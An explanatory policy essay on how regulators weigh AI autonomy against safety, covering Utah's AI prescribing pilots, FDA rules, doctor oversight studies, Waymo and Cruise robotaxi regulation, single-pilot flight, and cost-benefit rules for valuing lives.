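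The pilot began in the first stage and runs until October 2027. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases, which is just above the pass mark. Two more pilots, one for renewals and one for pelvic floor exercises, had permission by October but had not started. The state has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

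### Federal rules

Utah can suspend its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needed FDA permission first. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the state's renewal programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilots continue, but the agency could change its position, and a company planning to sell nationwide can't rely on that signal.

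Federal law treats software that advises health professionals differently from software that advises patients. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains which programs fall outside the agency's rules for devices. To fall outside them, a program must support a health professional's decision and let that person independently review the reasons for its advice. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify. The revision also relaxed the agency's approach to programs that recommend a single treatment when only one would be appropriate.

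A company can therefore avoid the cost of a trial like IDx-DR's by leaving the final decision to a doctor. This is reasonable if doctors catch the software's mistakes. If they mostly accept its advice, the rule gives companies a reason to employ a doctor who adds little safety, and patients miss out on both the protection of a trial and the savings from autonomy.

Generative AI, the kind that writes free text, is harder to assess than IDx-DR. It can give different answers to the same question, and a device maker may build its product on a model that another company updates. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper the FDA wrote for its outside advisers, discusses these problems and emphasises monitoring devices after sale as well as testing them beforehand. The agency can also approve a plan for future changes, so that a maker need not apply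 again for each update within it. This works best for changes the maker can predict.

In January 2026 the FDA began taking applications for TEMPO, a pilot that resembles Utah's approach. Selected companies may offer digital devices for chronic illnesses before getting the usual authorisation, while they collect data on how patients do. Devices are eligible whether or not they use generative AI, and the FDA planned to choose up to ten makers in each of four areas of medicine. The pilot is linked to a Medicare programme that ties payment to patients' results. A company paid this way can keep what it saves by using fewer doctors, whereas one paid per visit loses income when software replaces the visit.

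Utah is considering a longer-term arrangement modelled on how doctors qualify. The FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, and the state would then supervise the system through a "digital residency" and discipline it afterwards. The comparison with doctors is only partly apt, because a company can quickly replace a model that has finished its residency, and the new model would need some of the supervision again.

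### Do doctors improve the AI's decisions?

All these arrangements assume that a doctor makes the AI safer, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who used their normal resources. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The doctors often failed to benefit from a tool that was better at the task than they were, which fits what Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found among radiologists. But the written cases already contained the relevant facts, so the study did not test the ability to find them, which is much of a doctor's work.

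Doctors also follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience gave some protection, but not enough for a hospital to depend on. The researchers planted more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, which gave the radiologists more reason to be suspicious. Doctors using a good system could therefore be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

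Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that doctors need to supervise it. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so busier schedules or different patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that loses its AI for a day will do worse than it did before buying the AI.

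The best results come from having the AI check the doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. A model from OpenAI, which took part in the study, read the clinicians' notes as they worked and interrupted only when it detected a likely serious mistake. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries. The clinicians still made every decision, so this use of AI adds safety without saving labour.

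Utah uses the AI to save labour, and a doctor checks it. The state could test how well that check works by having some doctors decide cases before they see the AI's recommendation, and by planting a few unsuitable prescription renewals among the real ones, much as Yin and colleagues propose for other workers. A doctor who approves a planted renewal of a blood thinner for a bleeding patient would probably have approved a real one.

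## How transport weighs autonomy against safety

A robotaxi company, like Utah's prescribing companies, removes human supervision in stages. Unlike a patient who chooses to use an AI prescriber, a cyclist or road worker never agreed to share the street with a driverless car, so regulators have to decide for them how much evidence of safety is enough. Serious crashes are rare, so much of that evidence can come only from cars that are already driving themselves.

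### Permission in stages

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a car may drive itself, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company operating it may carry paying passengers.

| Stage | Agency | Who is in the car | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | A trained test driver | $5 million of insurance or an equivalent |
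| Testing without a driver | DMV | Nobody who can take over | A link to remote staff and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | DMV | Members of the public | An operating domain that the car cannot leave while driving itself |
| Paid driverless rides | Commission | Paying passengers | A passenger safety plan |

The DMV relies mainly on evidence from the company and does not give the car a driving test. It can restrict or suspend a permit later.

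Waymo received its permit to test without a driver in 2018 (Billington, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, 2018). It won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023 and began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. By then its cars had been driving on California freeways for years, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

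A company that wants to serve a larger area may need approval from both agencies again. On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a much wider operating domain for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gave the second approval almost nine months later. Waymo was responsible for part of that delay, since the safety plan it submitted dates from January 2026.

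Early stages of testing can reveal only frequent faults. Draft rules that the DMV published in 2025 asked for at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. If a car drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, its true rate of such crashes could still be as high as 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in the cities where Waymo operates. The car would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do, and about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show the same for serious injuries.

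Test drivers paid $25 an hour and averaging 15 miles an hour could cover 14 million miles for about $23 million in wages. A large company can afford that, but a small one may not be able to. Even then, the results would only show how safe the car is with a person ready to intervene. Regulators who let a company remove the driver earlier accept some uncertainty about rare harms, and they can limit the damage by allowing only a small fleet on slow roads.

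### Federal exemptions and the British standard

In the US, the federal government regulates vehicles, while the states mostly regulate who or what may drive them. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, some of which require equipment for a human driver, such as mirrors and a brake pedal. Waymo's Jaguars have this equipment, so the company could put them on the road without special federal permission.

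Zoox needed an exemption from federal vehicle safety standards because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2026 NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, granted one for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The law allows such exemptions if they serve the public interest and, on the usual grounds, if the vehicle is about as safe overall as one that meets the standards. An exemption does not certify that the software drives well.

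The cap limits how many people a hidden fault could hurt, but it also makes each vehicle more expensive. If Zoox had to recover $1 billion of development costs from two years of production at the cap, those costs would add $200,000 to each vehicle. Spread over 50,000 vehicles, they would add $20,000.

NHTSA is working on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026). In July the agency warned that driverless vehicles had repeatedly interfered with police and other first responders. In California, local emergency officials can now declare a temporary no-entry zone for driverless cars, and any already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. Such an order might have kept more cars out of the affected area during the San Francisco blackout.

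Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones.

How much higher depends on how many crashes those people cause. Suppose they drive 5% of all miles and cause 40% of injury crashes. Everyone else then crashes at 63% of the average rate. A car that crashes 20% less often than average would make the roads safer, but it would still crash more often than a careful driver.

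This standard is hard to check against crash data, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover. Waymo tests its software in simulation against a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers for the same reason.

The Act also changes who is responsible for a mistake. If an authorised car runs a red light while driving itself, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person must still insure the car and take over when the car gives proper warning. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

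### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and counts every crash regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts for the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, and are weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most.

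| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers had found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles.

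The comparison depends on several adjustments, including one for crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police reports and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious injury and airbag figures have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

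Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, so a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared the cars' insurance claims with those of human-driven cars from recent model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

Waymo chose the methods for most of this work, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published one in July. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash that driverless car companies had reported and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Allowing for chance in the Waymo count gives a range of about 60% to 76%.

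The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, from a small sample. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but its figure covers different years and leaves out crashes without injuries. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards busy districts, which gives San Francisco a high human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends partly on the benchmark, but both studies find a large one overall.

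Better driving can't prevent every crash. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type with the smallest reduction. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

These findings do not apply to other companies, which must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police among vehicles from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and 10 among Zoox's, but could not say whether either company's vehicles were safer than human drivers.

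### What the record can't show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human driving would lead to about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. If Waymo's true rate were half as high, the expected number would be one or two, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

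Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated in "Driving to Safety" (2016) that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without any deaths to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but not without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo's software did not cause that crash, but a fair comparison has to include it because human drivers' totals include such crashes too.

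Simulation gives some further evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation covered only crashes caused by human drivers, so it can't include a new kind of accident that only a driverless car would have.

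### The freeway ban

On May 18, 2026, several Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones. One passenger wrote that the car had gone through cones, swerved round trucks and left police behind (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Waymo paused freeway rides across the country. In June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. After updating the software, it returned to freeways in late July.

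On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on November 11 and made the order public on November 17. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV found the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV noted that the latest incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed earlier incidents in May.

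Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The Associated Press quotes the company as saying the construction zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo's cars still drive on ordinary streets, and the company continues to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

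The DMV's order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has given no timetable.

The freeway ban makes some trips much slower. A 15-mile trip takes 15 minutes at 60 miles an hour and an hour at 15, so many riders will choose a human driver instead. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. If one in ten would have used a freeway and half of those rides went elsewhere, the company would lose about $500,000 a week at $20 a ride. Waymo can afford that, and it would lose far more if one of its cars killed a road worker.

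### How both findings can be right

Waymo's crash record and the DMV's finding cover different things. The record covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives through a construction site and hits nobody.

A rough calculation shows how dangerous such near misses could be. Suppose Waymo's cars drove 20 million miles on freeways and entered construction zones 15 times, with a one in a hundred chance of killing a worker each time. The expected number of deaths would be 0.15. If human drivers cause one death per 200 million freeway miles, they would cause 0.1 over the same distance. Under these assumptions, Waymo's cars would be deadlier than human drivers on freeways even if they never crashed in any other way.

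The lack of injuries so far is weak evidence against this. If each entry had a one in a hundred chance of killing someone, there would still be an 86% chance that 15 entries would kill nobody. But if the chance were one in two hundred, the expected number of deaths would fall to 0.075, and replacing the cars with human drivers could cause more deaths overall. Nobody has published the freeway mileage or a good estimate of the danger of each entry, so the DMV had to decide without knowing which case was right.

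The cars also share their software, so any of them might have made the mistake that three made on November 5. The July update had already failed to fix the problem, which gave the DMV a good reason not to accept another update on trust.

Some safety officials worry that regulators will overreact to single events. Smart Cities Dive reports that in July Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, said people should judge these cars on data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video". That is good advice for judging overall safety, but the DMV acted on a repeated fault, and averages are a poor guide to a fault that appears only in one setting. Tsipursky argues that a robotaxi can be safer than a human driver overall and still cause serious problems in unusual situations. He wants manufacturers to show what their cars do when ordinary driving rules stop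 applying, such as when a construction worker waves traffic through.

Insurers have a similar problem when a company expands into new driving conditions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) considers how to price liability in that case. Waymo's millions of miles on city streets provide some evidence about its freeway driving, since the cars use the same sensors and much of the same software, but the same number of freeway miles would provide much more.

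Barring the cars only from freeways was a sensible compromise. It removed the known danger while leaving Waymo free to operate where its record is good. A ban covering only closed lanes would have cost Waymo less, but it would have depended on the cars recognising closures, which they had failed to do. Waymo can now gather the missing evidence through tests with a specialist on board. To show that its cars enter fewer than one in a thousand of the closures they meet, it would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. At 100 a week, that would take about seven months. The DMV could make the process fairer by publishing the number it wants.

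### Cruise

Cruise lost much more than access to freeways after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to put the car in a safe state, but the software had misjudged the collision and did not detect her under the car.

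On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said the company had first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and had not told them about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

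The loss of trust hurt Cruise far more than the fine did. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The suspension was not the only cause of GM's decision, but it left Cruise with very high costs and no driverless service while Waymo kept growing.

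Regulators who depend on a company's evidence have to punish concealment severely, because otherwise the company could gain by hiding a bad accident. So the different treatment of Cruise and Waymo makes sense. The DMV has accused Waymo of failing to fix a fault but not of hiding one, and has left it with a business that can pay for the repair.

### Requiring a human on board

Some cities and unions want a person in every driverless vehicle. In September 2026, Minneapolis was considering a proposal to require a human behind the wheel of Waymo's cars. Safety was a major reason for the proposal, but protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger one, according to *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026).

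A person on board who is paid $25 an hour costs $1.67 a mile in a car traveling at 15 miles an hour. How much safety that person adds depends on how often the car would crash without them. The table below generously assumes that they would prevent every crash.

| | Car that crashes as often as human drivers | Car with Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per injury crash prevented | $440,000 | $2.5 million |
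| Cost per serious injury crash prevented | $7.8 million | $150 million |

Keeping a human on board can be worth the money for a new system with little track record. For Waymo on ordinary streets, it is a very expensive way to prevent injuries. The person could also free a stuck car or move it out of an ambulance's way, but a city could deal with those problems more cheaply by requiring enough remote assistants and field crews.

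Protecting jobs is a separate argument for requiring a human on board. The rule would keep a driving job in every car, but passengers would pay for it through higher fares or lose the service altogether. A charge of $1 on each of Waymo's half a million weekly rides would raise $26 million a year for drivers who lose work, and would leave most of the saving from removing the driver in place. Drivers may reasonably prefer a job to a payment that politicians could later cut. But if the rule is meant to protect both safety and jobs, it is hard to know when it should end, because a better crash record weakens only the safety argument.

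In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In the first veto, he argued that the DMV already had the power to regulate the trucks, and he asked the state's labour agency to recommend ways to soften the effect on jobs. This approach usefully treated safety and employment as separate problems.

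The argument for keeping a human on board is stronger for trucks than for taxis. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, so a mistake can do more damage, and no driverless truck company has a mileage record close to Waymo's. But trucking companies also have more to gain from removing the driver. The American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking industry body, put drivers' pay and benefits at about 97 cents a mile in 2023, out of a total cost of $2.27. Drivers must also take ten hours off after 11 hours of driving. The trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes about 15 hours, so a truck with one driver spends another ten hours parked. If the same limit applied to the person on board a driverless truck, the owner would lose the extra driving hours as well as the saving on wages.

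Firms sometimes keep a human on board even when no law requires it. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which made the truck and had its own reputation to protect, had asked for one. Aurora bore the cost, although it said the truck did not need the observer to operate safely.

Smaller rules can also require a human indirectly. US law requires truck drivers to put warning triangles on the road behind a broken-down truck, which a driverless truck can't do. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal regulator refused in 2024 but gave it temporary permission in 2025. A rule like this should require that other drivers get enough warning, without specifying who or what provides it.

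### One pilot at the controls

Airlines already rely heavily on automation during cruise, the long middle part of a flight, but two pilots stay at the controls. Long flights therefore carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting. Under a proposal called *extended minimum crew operations*, one pilot would fly during cruise while the other rested, so some flights would need two pilots instead of three.

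The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of leaving one pilot at the controls while the other rests. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, and EASA published the results in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing. Nobody would cross-check the pilot's decisions, and the controls would be unattended during toilet breaks. A colleague woken in an emergency might be too groggy to help for several minutes.

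Past accidents support some of these concerns. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected, the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later, and the aircraft hit the ocean about three minutes after that. A second pilot did not save that flight, but a lone pilot would have had even less help. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

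Airlines can't prove the arrangement safe by trying it, because airliners have only about one fatal accident in every five million flights. By the same reasoning as for cars, showing that a new way of flying is no worse would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident. EASA therefore has to rely on simulators and analysis of what could go wrong, instead of building up a safety record in stages as California does with robotaxis.

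Keeping a third pilot on a 12-hour flight adds 12 pilot-hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that costs $2,400 per flight, or $8 for each of 300 passengers. An airline with 50 such flights a day would save about $44 million a year by using two pilots instead of three.

The saving could be large even compared with a serious loss of safety. If flying with one pilot at the controls doubled the rate of fatal accidents, there would be one more fatal accident for every five million flights, and airlines would save $12 billion over those flights. If the accident killed all 300 people on board, the saving would be $40 million for each additional death. The study did not establish a rate, so the real increase could be much larger or close to zero. EASA's test requires equal safety however large the saving.

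## How a society can decide how much safety to pay for

Europe's aviation regulator won't let one pilot fly alone while the other rests unless flying stays as safe as before, even if the change would save airlines $40 million for each additional death. An agency that decided how much safety is enough by putting a price on each death might allow it.

### Five rules

Under *cost–benefit analysis*, a safety measure is worth adopting if its total benefits exceed its total costs, with both measured in money. To put a money value on preventing deaths, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The value is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not what anyone would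 pay to save a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

An agency gets the most safety for its money if it puts the same dollar value on preventing a death in every program. If road barriers prevent a death for $2 million and another measure does so for $50 million, spending $50 million on barriers saves 25 people instead of one. But the total number of lives saved doesn't show who gains and who gets hurt. The calculation also needs a probability of harm, which may be unknown for a new AI system.

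Health economists usually measure the benefit of a treatment in years of life instead of lives saved. A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a year in full health, so two years at half that quality also count as one. NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, now normally recommends a new medicine if it costs no more than £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. The argument for a limit is that the budget is fixed, so money spent on one patient can't be spent on another. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 of ordinary spending. If that is still right, when the service spends £35,000 to gain one QALY, other patients lose about 2.7.

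The main objection to QALYs is that saving someone who is old or disabled counts for less, because that person has fewer healthy years to gain. NICE makes some exceptions to its usual limit. For very rare diseases it accepts up to £300,000 per QALY, because companies would otherwise have little reason to develop drugs for so few patients.

British workplace law puts the burden on whoever creates the risk. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard known as ALARP. It rests on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapse. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it would fail an ordinary cost–benefit analysis.

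HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, removing the risk is worth £9,283. If a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the company might have to spend about £93,000.

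The rule suits new technology, because the company usually knows more about the risk than anyone else and has to justify leaving a safeguard out. It also prevents an employer from using a cost–benefit analysis to drop recognised good practice without showing that the replacement works at least as well. Its weakness is that the multiple isn't fixed. HSE describes rules of thumb of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones, but the courts have not said how to choose.

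A fourth rule requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Engineers who work on driverless cars call this a *positive risk balance*. A German government commission adopted the rule in 2017, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). The commission said that licensing driverless cars is justified only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause. The rule is easy to explain and doesn't require putting a price on a life.

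This rule is harder to apply, because the result depends on which human driving the system is compared with. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A car that used only the safest roads could therefore have about a fifth of the death rate of human drivers on the most dangerous roads without driving any better than a person. The rule also doesn't require any further improvement once a system passes, even if a cheap one would save many lives.

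The fifth rule is precaution. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Precaution makes most sense when a mistake could not be corrected, as with the release of a dangerous virus. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of the rule forbid every option, because delay can also do irreversible harm. For example, a patient may die while a regulator waits for more evidence.

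### One system, five answers

Suppose a country's hospitals treat ten million patients a year, and mistakes in drug doses kill 100 of them. Each patient who dies loses five years of healthy life on average. An AI that set the doses without supervision would reduce the deaths to 95. The hospitals could then add three safeguards, one after another.

| Arrangement | Deaths a year | Added cost a year | Cost per death prevented | Cost per healthy year gained |
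|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95 | – | – | – |
| Add an automatic dose check | 75 | $4 million | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Pharmacists also approve the riskiest third of doses | 60 | $100 million | $6.7 million | $1.3 million |
| Pharmacists approve all the other doses too | 55 | $200 million | $40 million | $8 million |

The "at least as safe" rule allows the AI to work alone, since 95 deaths are fewer than 100. It doesn't even require the automatic check, which would save 20 people a year at a cost of $200,000 each.

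With a limit of $45,000 per healthy year gained, close to the top of NICE's range, the hospitals would add the automatic check but no pharmacists. Under cost–benefit analysis at $14.2 million per death prevented, pharmacists would also approve the riskiest third of doses, but not the rest. Under the British rule, pharmacists would have to approve every dose if the multiple were three, which raises the limit to $42.6 million per death prevented, but not if it were two.

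Precaution addresses a risk that the table leaves out, a fault in the software that all the hospitals use. Such a fault could give thousands of patients the wrong dose on the same night. If nobody can rule that out, a cautious regulator might limit the AI to a few hospitals or ban it. But with every safeguard in place, the AI would prevent 45 deaths a year nationally, so a three-year ban would lead to 135 avoidable deaths if the fault never appeared.

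The largest gap is between the two ways of pricing health. If a death is valued at $14.2 million and takes five years of life, each lost year is valued at $2.84 million, about 63 times the limit per healthy year. The gap is this large partly because these patients have few healthy years left, and partly because the value of a statistical life measures what people would pay for safety, while a health service can spend only its budget. A country that used the value of a statistical life for roads and the limit per healthy year for hospitals could save more lives by moving money from roads to hospitals.

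The rules have more in common than the table suggests, since four of the five support the automatic check. Introducing it in a few hospitals first would limit the damage from a shared fault while those hospitals collect evidence. The rules differ mainly on whether pharmacists should approve doses, the most expensive form of supervision.

### The case against waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to measure how waiting for safer self-driving cars would affect US road deaths. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They used a computer model to estimate deaths under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and spread.

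RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. People adopt these faster, and they drive 80% of all miles within 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

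Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the short term under most of the assumptions. Over the long term, waiting led to about the same number of deaths at best and more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

Most of the lives saved by self-driving cars would be saved in later decades, and the large totals depend on the cars becoming much safer and much more common. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If self-driving cars that were 10% safer had driven 5% of the miles, they would have saved about 185 people that year. In RAND's model, the cars become safer by driving on public roads. RAND says the model works out the consequences of the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how fast the cars will improve or spread.

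Kalra and Groves found that delaying the wide use of driverless cars would do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without it, but they thought this implausible. Waymo's record is partly evidence against them, since its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after only 7.1 million driverless miles. But by then the company had spent more than a decade on development, and its cars worked in only a few cities. A small fleet can evidently become very safe, but it may take a long time.

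Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, when RAND published the report. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the report. The report's assumptions matter more than this connection, since readers can vary them and see how the results change.

### Replies to RAND

Kalra pointed out that a crash could cause a backlash that "could grind the industry to a halt". She thought the right time to introduce self-driving cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Suppose a backlash would reduce the lives saved by early introduction from 1.1 million to 300,000. Introducing the cars early would still save more lives on average than waiting, unless the chance of a backlash was above 65%. Cruise's collapse shows that one crash can lead to the end of a company, although Waymo continued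 to grow afterwards.

Koopman and Widen argue that a 10% improvement may not come from the automation. In their example, self-driving cars have fewer fatal crashes only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and the same cars would be even safer with a person driving. A regulator who saw only the 10% would credit the software with a benefit from a cheaper device. Comparing self-driving cars with human-driven cars of the same age and equipment avoids this mistake.

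They also object to shifting harm from one group to another. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a car which kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians "may not be acceptable", even though it saves 900 lives overall. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a more extreme case in which automation cuts annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light.

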